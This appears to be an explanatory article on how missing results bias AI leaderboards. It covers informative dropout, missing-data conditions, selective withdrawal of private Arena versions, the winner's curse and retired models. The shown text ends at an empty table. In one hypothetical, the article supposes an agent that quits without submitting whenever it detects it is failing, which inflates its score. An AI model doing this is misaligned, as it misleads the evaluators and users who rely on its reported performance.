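# Informative dropout and missing comparisons in AI model leaderboards

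## What is missing from an AI leaderboard, and when does it bias the ranking?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, or agents built on them, by score. An agent is a model with tools and a job that takes many steps, such as repairing software. Developers quote a model's rank when they release it, and people choosing a model often start with the leaderboard. Some results are missing from the records behind these tables. A developer may test a version and never publish its score, a site may stop entering an old model into new comparisons, and a model may return nothing on some of the questions. Often the missing results only make a score less precise. They bias the ranking when they are missing because of what they would have been, and this happens to some models more than to others. Medical statisticians can face the same problem when patients leave trials early. They call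 it informative dropout, and much of their work on it applies to leaderboards with little change.

### Tables and battles

One kind of leaderboard is a grid with a row for each model and a column for each task. Each cell holds the outcome of a run, meaning one attempt at the task by the model. A model's score is usually the average of its row. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) write such a grid as a matrix with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and separately list the cells that have results.

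Even large, careful leaderboards have missing results. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that 181 of the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face runs, lacked complete results. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of eighteen models for repetitive writing, is missing 232 outputs, or 1.15 percent of the total, and its scorer averages whatever outputs are there. All the missing outputs are from three models. One of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, has no output for 77 of its 270 workplace-chat items, including every item in six of the 27 chat scenarios, so its chat score is an average over different questions from the other models' scores. The effect on the ranking was small in this case. Rescoring on only the scenarios that all eighteen models completed did not change either end of the ranking and moved seven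 models in the middle, each within its published range of plausible ranks.

The other kind of leaderboard compares models in pairs. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and may vote for the better one. Each comparison is called a battle. The best-known example is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the site with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Arena now counts more than 82 million votes. According to its *FAQ*, only votes cast before users learn the models' names affect the ranking.

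At the end of 2023 the site's operators, then a research group called LMSYS, replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model, which gave them "significantly more stable ratings", as they explained in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). It gives each competitor i a single strength, s_i, and derives every win probability from the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A gap of one unit, called a logit, gives the stronger model a 73 percent chance, and a gap of two gives it 88 percent. Ranking software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences in strength enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change the probabilities, and a leaderboard can set its zero point anywhere.

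Published ratings use the chess scale instead of logits. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the win probability is 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)), where R is the rating. Setting the two formulas equal gives R = (400 / ln 10) × s plus a constant, so one logit is about 174 points. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of battles. A lead of ten points means winning a little over 51 percent, so two models that swap places over a few points are nearly evenly matched.

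The formula also estimates the results of missing comparisons. If model X beats Y 73 percent of the time and Y beats Z 73 percent of the time, it gives X an 88 percent chance of beating Z, whether or not X and Z have been compared. This lets a site rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair, but it relies on one number per model being enough to describe how people choose. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* that the ranking can be biased when preferences are circular, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

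### Where results go missing

Some results are never made public. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer can enter an unreleased model under a codename. Arena tests the model until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it, and then shares the results privately with the developer. A version whose score never appears, or appears and is later removed, is a withdrawn submission. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions from Meta before a single release. Grids have a similar gap, the unpublished score. A developer can run ten benchmarks in-house and publish only six of the scores in the launch announcement, so any site that collects announced scores will lack the other four.

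Comparisons can also go missing after a model is listed. Arena reserves the right to retire a model from battles, for instance when there is a newer model in the same series or when several companies offer cheaper models with better scores. A retired model keeps its listed score but enters no new comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records additions but not retirements, which are in a separate public list on GitHub, so readers of the ranking have to look them up.

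Even among models in active service, many pairs are rarely compared. Two hundred models make 19,900 pairs, and although Arena normally samples public models with equal probability, it samples new and leading ones more often. A battle also produces no result if the user closes the window without voting.

The most common gap on a grid is the skipped task, one for which a model has no scored outcome, whatever the reason. The model may have refused the question, run out of time, or written its answer in a form that the scoring program could not read, or the connection to the developer's servers may have failed. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, unreadable answers account for about 5 percent of results in one experiment, and failed calls to the models' servers account for 28 percent of results in parts of another.

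How much these gaps bias the ranking depends less on their size than on their cause. A server failure loses answers regardless of their quality, but a developer who withdraws a codenamed model has usually seen its score, so the decision to withdraw may depend on how well the model did.

### Patients who leave and runs that stop

Suppose 100 patients take a new drug. Sixty improve by ten points on a health scale and 40 get worse by ten points, so the average change is an improvement of two points. If 30 of the 40 who are getting worse leave the trial, the doctors measure only the remaining 70 at the end. This change in the group raises the average improvement to just over seven points, even though the drug is no better than before.

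*Health status in the TORCH study of COPD* (Jones, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) examines a three-year trial of inhaled drugs for a chronic lung disease. Patients who began in poor health or declined faster were more likely to leave early, and those still in the trial after 30 months had, on average, not declined at all. Dropout was also uneven, with 45 percent of the patients on placebo leaving, compared with 35 percent of those on the combined drug. The placebo group lost more of its sickest members, so it looked healthier than it should have, and the trial probably understated the drug's benefit. Whether dropout makes a treatment look better or worse than it is depends on which group loses more of its sickest patients. This difference between groups matters most for a ranking, because missing data that inflates every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the order.

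A related idea is censoring, which means that observation stops before the outcome occurs, so we know only that it had not happened by then. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) lists three causes: the study closes first, the researchers lose touch with the patient, or another event makes further follow-up impossible. An agent that is still working when the tester ends the run after two hours is censored in the same sense, because we don't know whether it would have finished in three.

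Standard methods for censored data assume that patients whose follow-up ends at a given time have the same prospects as those who remain in the study. A fixed time limit meets this assumption because it stops every unfinished run at the same point. An agent that gives up when it is stuck violates it, as does a patient who leaves because the treatment is making them ill. *Survival Analysis Part IV* cautions that such informative censoring is hard to identify and its effect hard to assess.

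### A benchmark with 100 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, each publicly labeled by difficulty. Model A attempts every task, while Model B attempts all the easy tasks but only ten of the hard ones. The leaderboard divides the number of tasks each model solved by the number it attempted.

| Model | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Listed score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
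| A | 54 of 60 (90%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |
| B | 51 of 60 (85%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 53 of 70 (76%) |

The leaderboard lists B twelve points above A, although A did better on both the easy and the hard tasks. B ranks higher only because hard tasks make up 14 percent of its record and 40 percent of A's. If A had attempted only ten hard tasks, as B did, and solved them at its own rate of 25 percent, it would have scored about 81 percent and ranked above B.

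So the listed order is unfair to A. To judge how good B is, we also need to know why thirty of its cells are blank.

### Why the cells are blank

The statistician Donald Rubin set out the standard way of thinking about missing data in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). He asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing and analyse only what is left. His answer depended on a condition he named "missing at random". Textbooks now credit him with a scheme of three conditions, but Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, note that the phrase "missing completely at random" does not occur in the 1976 paper, which paired "missing at random" with "observed at random".

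Enders (2022) sets out the modern version in *Introduction to Missing Data*. Let M equal 1 when a result is missing. Let Y_obs be the results the analyst has and Y_mis the values the missing results would have had.

- Missing completely at random: Pr(M = 1 | Y_obs, Y_mis) = Pr(M = 1). Whether a result is missing has nothing to do with any result, seen or unseen.
- Missing at random: Pr(M = 1 | Y_obs, Y_mis) = Pr(M = 1 | Y_obs). Whether a result is missing depends only on things that somebody recorded.
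- Missing not at random: the left-hand side does not simplify. Whether a result is missing depends on the unseen result itself, even after allowing for everything on record.

The middle name misleads nearly everyone at first, since results that are "missing at random" can follow a strict and deliberate pattern.

If an unreliable server had wiped out thirty of B's tasks regardless of what they were, the results would be missing completely at random, and B's average over the other seventy would be a fair but slightly noisier estimate of its score on all hundred. According to *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, most simple fixes work only under this condition, and averaging the available scores is one of the simplest. B's record rules this out because all thirty blanks are among the forty hard tasks. A random failure would have hit about eighteen easy tasks and twelve hard ones, and the chance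 of it hitting only hard tasks is about 3 in 100 million billion.

Perhaps B's developer ran every easy task but, to save money, only ten of the forty hard ones, chosen at random. Then the results are missing at random, because the difficulty label explains the skips and, among the hard tasks, whether B skipped a task is unrelated to how it would have done. The ten it attempted are a fair sample of the forty, so we would expect it to solve about six of the thirty it skipped. The listed 76 percent is still wrong, because the plain average doesn't account for difficulty. Missing at random means only that the information needed to correct the score exists. If the benchmark's owners never published the difficulty labels, an outsider would be no better off than if the skips had depended on the unseen results. Enders calls this missing not at random "by omission".

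Or perhaps B is an agent that stops without submitting anything when it detects that it is failing. Then B would have failed all thirty of the tasks it left blank, and the results are missing not at random.

B has six extra successes under one story and none under the other, so its ability differs between them, but we can't tell from B's results which story is right. The table below shows the calculation for a single hard task.

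| | Skips ignore the outcome | Skips fall only on failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B's true chance of solving the task | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a skip if B would have solved it | 75% | 0% |
| Chance of a skip if B would have failed it | 75% | 79% |
| Record shows a success | 5% | 5% |
| Record shows a failure | 20% | 20% |
| Record shows a blank | 75% | 75% |

An analyst can see only the last three rows, which are the same in both columns. Over forty hard tasks, both columns predict two successes, eight failures and thirty blanks, which is exactly B's record. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues showed in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any account in which the unseen results drive the gaps, there is another in which they do not, and it fits the observed data equally well. The two accounts differ only in what they imply about the missing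 results. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the grid, such as the logs of B's runs or a fresh attempt at the thirty tasks.

Statistical tests do not solve this problem. Enders simulated 275 pain patients and deleted half of their depression scores in two ways. In one version, patients who reported little control over their pain were more likely to lose their scores; in the other, the most depressed patients were. The usual test compares recorded control over pain between patients with and without a depression score, and it found a significant difference in the same direction in both versions. Such a test can provide evidence that results are not missing completely at random, but it cannot show which of the other two conditions holds, and a null result does not show that the gaps are harmless. Kearns found no link between incomplete records and model size, publication date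 or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models. That seems reasonable with 4 percent of the models affected, but it remains a judgment that these checks cannot confirm.

The treatment of missing results matters more in *MIRROR*, where the gaps are larger. Tests suggested that results were not missing completely at random. The benchmark's main finding is a drop in one measure of failure between two test conditions. The drop is 72.9 percent using only complete results, and the same after inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to results that were less likely to be observed. If every blank counts as a wrong answer, the measure still drops, but by only 55.5 percent. Failed server calls are plausibly accidental, which would favour the larger figure, but that is a judgment about servers that the scores cannot confirm.

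Even specialists find it hard to sort missing results into these conditions. Qu and colleagues, who simulated all three for AI benchmarks, group safety refusals with slow connections as missing completely at random, but then give questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of missing not at random. The second classification seems closer to the truth, since a refusal depends on the question and quite possibly on whether the model could have answered it. Their simulation also supports the point about uneven losses. When it hid every wrong answer on certain questions for all models, their method still recovered the order of the models well. Hiding only B's wrong answers would distort a ranking much more.

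Collecting more results of the same kind does not remove the bias. Suppose the benchmark grows a hundredfold, to 10,000 tasks, and B still skips three-quarters of the hard ones. The margin of error around B's score shrinks from about ten points either way on 70 attempts to about one point on 7,000, but the score stays at 76 percent. That figure is still not an estimate of B's score on the whole benchmark.

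All of this applies to battles too. Frauen and colleagues state the assumptions behind their ranking method. One is that votes are missing at random, meaning that, given the user's question, whether two models were compared has nothing to do with which one the user would have preferred. The other, called positivity, is that every pair has some chance of being compared. Arena's ordinary sampling fits the first assumption well, because Arena itself sets the odds of each match. Arena says in its policy that the scores "remain unbiased" however it sets those odds, because the calculation reweights the votes. This argument covers the matches Arena draws, but not a codenamed model whose developer withdrew it after seeing a poor score, because the score then decided whether the public would ever see the result. Reweighting also can't recover battles that had no chance of happening. When a site retires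 one model before another is released, their order depends on the Bradley-Terry formula and the other models that link them.

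## How much does withdrawing weak submissions raise a published score?

If a developer tests several codenamed versions on Arena, releases only the one with the highest rating, and withdraws the rest, the published rating will usually be too high, even if the versions are identical. Each rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so by chance it will be somewhat higher or lower than the version's true strength. The highest of several ratings is more likely to be too high than too low.

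Singh and colleagues give a short proof that the highest of several ratings tends to exceed a single one whenever the score has some randomness in it. Let F(x) be the chance that one version's rating is x or lower. The highest of N ratings is x or lower only if all N are. For identical versions with separate votes, the chance of that is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so the highest rating is more likely than a single rating to exceed x.

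### The gain when all versions are equal

The size of the gain depends on how noisy the ratings are. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, the estimate of a model's strength has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 2/√n logits. One logit is about 174 points on Arena's scale, so the standard error is about 347/√n points. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 after 1,000, the minimum Arena accepts. Votes between unevenly matched models provide slightly less information, so the standard error is about 4 percent larger against opponents that the model beats 64 percent of the time.

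If the errors follow a normal distribution, standard tables give the expected value of the highest of N draws in standard errors. Multiplying that value by the size of the standard error, 11 or 6.3 points, converts it to rating points.

| Identical versions tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
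| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. At 3,000 votes, going from 27 versions to 50 adds less than two points, whereas cutting the votes from 3,000 to 1,000 adds at least nine points in either row.

A gain of 13 points has a small effect on win rate, raising it from 50 to about 52 percent of battles, but a much larger effect on rank. Suppose one developer tests 27 identical versions of a model and a rival submits a single model that is equally good, with the same number of votes for each. Each of the 28 entries is equally likely to get the highest rating, so the first developer ranks above the rival 27 times in 28, or 96 percent of the time. Even if the rival's model is ten points stronger, it still ranks below the best of the 27 nearly two times in three, at 3,000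 votes each. If every developer tested the same number of versions, they would all gain about the same amount from chance, and the order would mostly stay the same.

### When the versions really differ

Developers usually test versions that differ in training data or settings, and some are better than others. Choosing the version with the highest score raises the published score partly through luck and partly through real improvement, and the two effects can be separated.

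Suppose the true ratings of a developer's versions have a standard deviation of σ_true, and the votes add random error with a standard deviation of σ_noise. The observed ratings then have a standard deviation of √(σ_true² + σ_noise²). The expected lead of the highest observed rating over the family's average is this standard deviation times the same multiplier as before, 2.00 for 27 versions. If both distributions are normal, a share σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck. The next table shows the results for 27 versions with 3,000 votes each.

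| Spread of true ratings | Lead of the top rating over the average | Real improvement | Luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 13 points | 0 points | 13 points |
| 5 points | 16 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| 10 points | 24 points | 17 points | 7 points |
| 20 points | 42 points | 38 points | 4 points |

As the versions differ more in quality, the total lead grows but the part due to luck shrinks, because the version that scores highest in the votes is more likely to be truly better.

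Singh and colleagues call the best version's whole lead over the developer's average version "bias" and point out that it does not vanish however many votes come in. In their example, 50 versions have a true spread of 20 points, and they put the bias at about 56 points. They use the approximation √(2 ln N), where N is the number of versions, which is accurate only for very large N. The standard tables give about 47 points, of which about 43 reflect real differences between the versions. The best-scoring version therefore does win more Arena battles than the developer's average version, and more votes would confirm this.

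Withdrawing weak submissions may still be unfair to other developers. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, developer A has a slightly weaker family of models than developer B but ranks higher because it tests many versions and publishes the best, while B submits only one. If A's published model is better than B's, the leaderboard ranks those two models correctly and is misleading only about which developer builds better models in general. B may well have had a stronger version but no way to tell which it was. Singh and colleagues argue that developers commonly finish with several candidates of similar quality, each better at different things, and that a clear lead on Arena can decide which one they release. Without Arena results for each candidate, a developer has to guess which one voters will like best.

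Users also benefit from the improvement only if they get the version that was tested. In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed on Arena was not the one users could download. Arena described the listed version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It said that Meta should have made this clearer, and added the downloadable version to the site as a separate entry.

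### Private testing before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues found the private versions by collecting 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day, and asking the anonymous models who they were. They traced 64 private models to ten providers and could not identify the provider of 14 others. Twenty-seven belonged to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Another 16 Meta versions were on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Models can be wrong about their own origin, which weakens the method. Several of Arena's own experimental systems said they came from OpenAI or Google, and the researchers had to reassign them by name. But the Meta versions answered quite consistently, and a sample of 150 battles a day is more likely to undercount versions than to overcount them.

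In the abstract of their paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Singh and colleagues add that the version Meta chose ranked second on the leaderboard. The other versions' ratings and vote counts are still private, so nobody outside Meta and Arena can say how much the selection raised the score. If all 27 versions had been equally good and had received 3,000 votes each, luck would have contributed about 13 points. If they had differed greatly in quality, luck would have contributed less and real improvement more.

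Nine of the thirteen researchers worked for organisations with models on the leaderboard they criticise. Eight were at the AI company Cohere or its research arm, which had entered several models, and one was at the Allen Institute for AI. They disclose Cohere's submissions and explain that the study began when they noticed one of Cohere's models appearing in fewer battles than they expected. Their employers' stake in the leaderboard might have influenced what they chose to call unfair, but it doesn't affect their count of private versions.

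Arena rejected the charge of favouritism in a public response. It wrote that its rules for testing unreleased models had been online since March 1, 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It said that larger companies submitted more because they built more, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs, and believe that only some developers knew they could test several at once. Arena's response partly supports this belief, because it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing rules did not make this clear.

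### The simulation and the live test

The best-known number from the dispute is also the least reliable. Singh and colleagues simulated battles for a family of versions with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the highest rating as the number of versions rose to 50. A summary box in the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions, but the main text and an appendix put it at about 50 points for twenty. These figures cannot both describe the same simulation, since the gain must be larger with twenty versions than with ten. The 50-point figure is more credible because it appears where the paper explains the simulation, while the 100-point figure appears only in the box. Neither figure is in the NeurIPS abstract or the text of the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues, which still include the simulation of two competing developers and the live test.

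Arena objected that the original claim of more than 100 points depends on the spread of the simulated ratings, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is correct, and it applies to the lower figure too. For the best of twenty versions to beat the average by 50 points, the ratings must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per version, nearly all of that spread would come from real differences between versions, and only about three of the 50 points would be luck. The simulation therefore shows what a developer could gain by choosing among quite different models. It has little bearing on how far a published rating overstates a model's true strength.

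Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For the same case with identical versions, the appendix by Singh and colleagues gives 17.7 points using their shortcut, and the standard tables give 14. The two sides' estimates differ by only about 7 points on this narrower question.

Singh and colleagues also ran a live test. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that processes images, without telling Arena they were identical. One copy got a rating of 1069 (±19/23, the distances from the rating to each end of its interval) and the other got 1052 (±21/22). Four other models ranked between them.

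Arena replied that the intervals overlap and that the difference is within the expected noise. It also complained that the researchers had left the intervals out, and their revised paper includes them. Arena is right about the noise. If these are 95 percent intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points and the difference between them has a standard error of about 15, so identical copies would end up 17 or more points apart over a quarter of the time. But the concern about selection remains, because a developer who may keep the higher rating and withdraw the lower one benefits from this noise even when the copies are identical. Arena also wrote that there was no evidence the rankings would differ. That may be true of its official ranks, which took the intervals into account, but a reader who went by the scores would have placed one copy several models above the other.

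A second pair was two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been finalists inside Cohere, and each did slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 (±29/25) and 1059 (±18/23), with nine models in between. These intervals also overlap, but only slightly, and the 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error. Two equal models would produce a gap that large about 3 percent of the time. So voters probably did like one version more, though two ratings are not enough to estimate the difference precisely. This result is consistent with Arena's claim that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model. It also shows how much a developer can learn from a private test, since Cohere's internal measures had not separated the two versions.

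The live test confirms that the mechanism exists on the real site, but it included only one pair of each kind, which is too few to estimate the average size of the effect. The arithmetic above is a better guide to that.

### Fresh votes and the current rules

Arena's strongest argument is that the luck fades. Votes cast after release had no part in choosing the version, so they are as likely to lower its rating as to raise it. If Arena combines them with the votes from the private test, the luck shrinks roughly in proportion:

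remaining luck = initial luck × test votes / (test votes + fresh votes)

If 27 identical versions are tested on 3,000 votes each, the best one's score starts about 13 points too high through luck. This excess falls to just under 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and about 6 after 3,000, and it takes roughly 35,000 to bring it below one point. Popular models collect that many votes, but others may not, particularly if Arena retires them early. A rating based only on the fresh votes would contain no luck from the selection, but with 2,000 votes its standard error would be nearly 8 points.

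In its response, Arena said it had previously listed privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes after its release. This would have only partly removed the effect of luck. For the best of 27 identical versions with 2,000 test votes each, the points gained by luck would fall from 16 to 8 by the time the label was removed.

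The rules have changed in stages since then. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a mid-2025 version that the site has replaced, allowed all developers to test multiple versions and withdraw them, and had no label for scores that began in private testing. Arena's policy dated April 30, 2026 has such a label, as does the current text, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The label is now "preliminary", and it applies to any model tested anonymously and later released, not just to those tested alongside more than ten other versions. However, it stays only until the model has "enough fresh votes", and the policy does not give a number. Depending on how many votes Arena considers enough, this could be stricter or looser than the original promise.

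Developers can still test several versions at once, subject to the site's capacity, with no stated maximum. They can still withdraw a version, but they can't stop the test of a model that is already public. LMArena has said that it publishes the score of any model that is eventually released, so a developer can't hide the poor rating of a model it releases. It can still decline to release the versions that did poorly, which is enough to produce all the luck shown in the first table.

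Arena has also responded to confusion like that over Llama 4. It now lists a model shortly before release only after the developer confirms in writing that the tested version is identical to the release version. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

None of this shows how many versions a developer tested to get a given rating. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models, when the site had just over three million votes, but did not break the count down by developer. An outsider who had the number of versions and the votes for each could estimate how much of a rating was due to luck and subtract it. The mid-2025 policy promised to share every vote behind the public leaderboard from July 1, 2025, which would at least have let outsiders recalculate ratings from the votes alone, but the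 current policy promises only "portions of our data".

Arena has meanwhile become a large business whose customers include the companies it ranks. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, started in September 2025 and sells model developers and other companies detailed analyses based on Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Neither report suggests that paying customers get better ratings, but the service gives Arena a commercial reason to keep developers happy with its rules on private tests. It may also give paying developers another way to compare versions before they choose one. The current policy doesn't mention the service.

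### The same luck among published scores

Selection can inflate the top score even when nobody withdraws a submission. When many models are nearly equal, the top one ranks first partly because the benchmark happened to contain tasks that suited it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on AI benchmarks. They treat a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks, and define a model's true score as its average over that larger set. For each position in the ranking, they measure the average difference between the listed score and the true score of the model in that position. Among equally good models, the listed score is on average above the true score near the top of the ranking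 and below it near the bottom.

To estimate how much a leader tends to benefit from the draw of tasks, they use a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 software engineering tasks when they copied its results. In each of 5,000 rounds, they draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank the models again on those tasks. They then compare the new leader's score on the drawn tasks with its score on all 500. Because smaller samples are noisier, they multiply the average difference by √(268/500), or about 0.73.

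Each sample is deliberately smaller than the full 500 tasks because the listed gaps between close competitors are partly luck, and an ordinary bootstrap, which redraws all 500, gives them too much weight. In smaller samples, noise is much larger than these gaps, so nearly equal models often change order, as they would on a new benchmark.

Two entries shared the lead on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2 percent. The bootstrap estimate of the inflation was 0.9 percentage points, which gives a corrected score of 78.3 percent. A score of 79 percent on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the best of 13 equal models would gain about 3 points if their errors were independent. The errors are probably correlated, because models tend to find the same tasks hard, and a sample with many easy tasks raises all their scores. The bootstrap accounts for this by drawing each task together with every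 model's result on it.

Still, 0.9 points is large compared with the margins at the top. The two leaders came first in only 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the redrawn rankings, and the third-place model in 26.4 percent. Xu and colleagues put models in the same tier when their plausible ranges of ranks overlap, which places 13 of the 173 entries in the top tier. They also looked at the 13 times the top score rose during 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. This comparison is a little harsh, because the previous record was also a winner's score and so presumably inflated too, and part of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the other. A small rise is weak evidence of progress, but a rise of less than 0.9 points does not show that there was none.

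Across the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It exceeded one point on seven benchmarks, and twelve had more than one model in the leading tier.

The researchers checked the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. Averaged over 200 splits and then over the benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by 2.38 points. After the correction, the difference was 0.73 points. In a separate simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores, the correction cut the winner's inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. Both checks suggest that the correction removes most, but not all, of the effect of luck.

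The leaders did solve 79.2 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so the correction only makes sense for readers who care about other tasks. Most people read the score as a forecast of how a model will do on other work, and for them the lower figure is the better guess. A larger benchmark would reduce the inflation slowly, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the 0.9 points would take about 2,000 tasks.

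Xu and colleagues take the set of entries as given, so they correct only for luck among models whose results are in the grid. If a developer ran ten versions on SWE-bench Verified in-house and submitted only the best, the 0.9 points do not include the luck of that first selection. Correcting for it would require the results of the other nine versions, or at least an accurate count of them and some idea of how much the versions differed.

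## What happens to a ranking when models are retired?

A retired model collects no new votes, so its place in the ranking depends on how it did against the opponents and questions of its time. That place can still be right years later, but only if recorded comparisons link old models to new ones and the questions have not changed much.

### How many models stop being compared

Singh and colleagues checked how often 243 public models appeared on Arena between March 3 and April 23, 2025. Of these, 205 had nearly stopped appearing, with an average of ten or fewer battles. Arena's public code listed only 47 models as retired. The retirement rate was 80 percent for proprietary models, 87.8 percent for open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and 89 percent for fully open-source ones. An appendix implies that the last two figures are swapped, but the difference between them is too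 small to matter.

The researchers describe all 205 models as "silently deprecated", meaning that Arena stopped using them without notice, but their own figures contradict this. They say that 64 percent of the silently retired models were open-weight or open-source. That would be 131 of the 205, but the leaderboard had only 124 such models. The rates in the appendix suggest that Arena retired about 167 models without notice, which is still a large number, and had listed the other 38 or so as deprecated.

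The difference between licences is harder to interpret. Arena's rule at the time let it retire a model after 3,000 votes if its developer had two newer models in the same series "and/or" more than three companies offered better models at the same price or less. This rule removes old and weak models first. If open models were more often old or weak, Arena would retire more of them even when applying the rule evenly. Singh and colleagues do not compare models of similar age and rank, so they can't separate the effect of the licence from that of the rule. They do report that some retired models did not meet the stated criteria, and point out that "and/or" makes the rule hard to check.

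Arena has since become more open about retirements. In its reply to the audit, it promised to "explicitly mark which models are retired". Its mid-2025 policy called for a public list of every model retired from battles from June 15, 2025. The current policy keeps the list but no longer includes a minimum number of votes, and it does not include a commitment to mark retired models beside their scores. The changelog lists retirements only occasionally, such as two in June 2026.

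Someone who looks only at the ranking can miss a model's departure. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 (High) dropped off the overall list in the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, but gives no reason.

### Ranking through shared opponents

Retiring a model does not have to damage a ranking. If model X is retired before model Z arrives, the Bradley-Terry model can still compare them through any model Y that has been compared with both, by adding the gap in strength between X and Y to the gap between Y and Z. Longer chains of comparisons work the same way.

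Comparing X with Z through other models requires two conditions. The battles must involve the same kinds of questions, because a win over Y on one kind may be weak evidence about results on another. The comparison graph, the network that joins every pair of models that have met, must also be connected. If no chain of battles links X to Z, there are no gaps to add up.

Each link in a chain of comparisons also adds some error. If two evenly matched models are compared 1,000 times, the standard error of their estimated rating gap is about 11 points. For two models nine such links apart, it is about 33 points. Real leaderboards connect models through many chains, which reduces the error, but comparisons across several generations of models are still less certain than comparisons within one.

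### When the graph falls apart

The mathematician Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the Bradley-Terry calculation has a single, finite answer if and only if, however you split the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the same condition using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each battle. It must be possible to get from any model to any other by following the arrows.

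Suppose a site retires two old models, P and Q, the day before it adds two new ones, R and S, so the old models never battle the new ones. P has won 60 of its 100 battles with Q, and R has won 60 of its 100 with S. The calculation puts P about 70 points above Q and R about 70 points above S, but it can't determine whether the new pair is better than the old. Adding 400 points to both R and S would not change the predicted result of any battle in the record, so the ratings would fit the record equally well. A million more battles within each pair would not help. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) makes the same point about any set of models that splits into groups with no battles between them.

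Suppose Q returns for ten battles with R and loses them all. This connects the graph, but Ford's condition still fails because neither old model has beaten a new one. If R is 400 points stronger than Q, its chance of winning all ten is 39 percent. At 800 points the chance is 91 percent, and at 1,200 it is 99 percent. A larger gap always fits the results better, so the estimate has no finite value.

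A single win for Q would fix this. If R wins nine of the ten votes, it is about 382 points ahead. If it wins eight, it is 241 points ahead, so changing one vote moves both new models by about 140 points relative to the old ones. The estimate can therefore be poor even when Ford's condition guarantees that it exists.

Singh and colleagues simulated a broken graph with seven models, whose true ratings were:

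| Model | A | B | C | D | F | E | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
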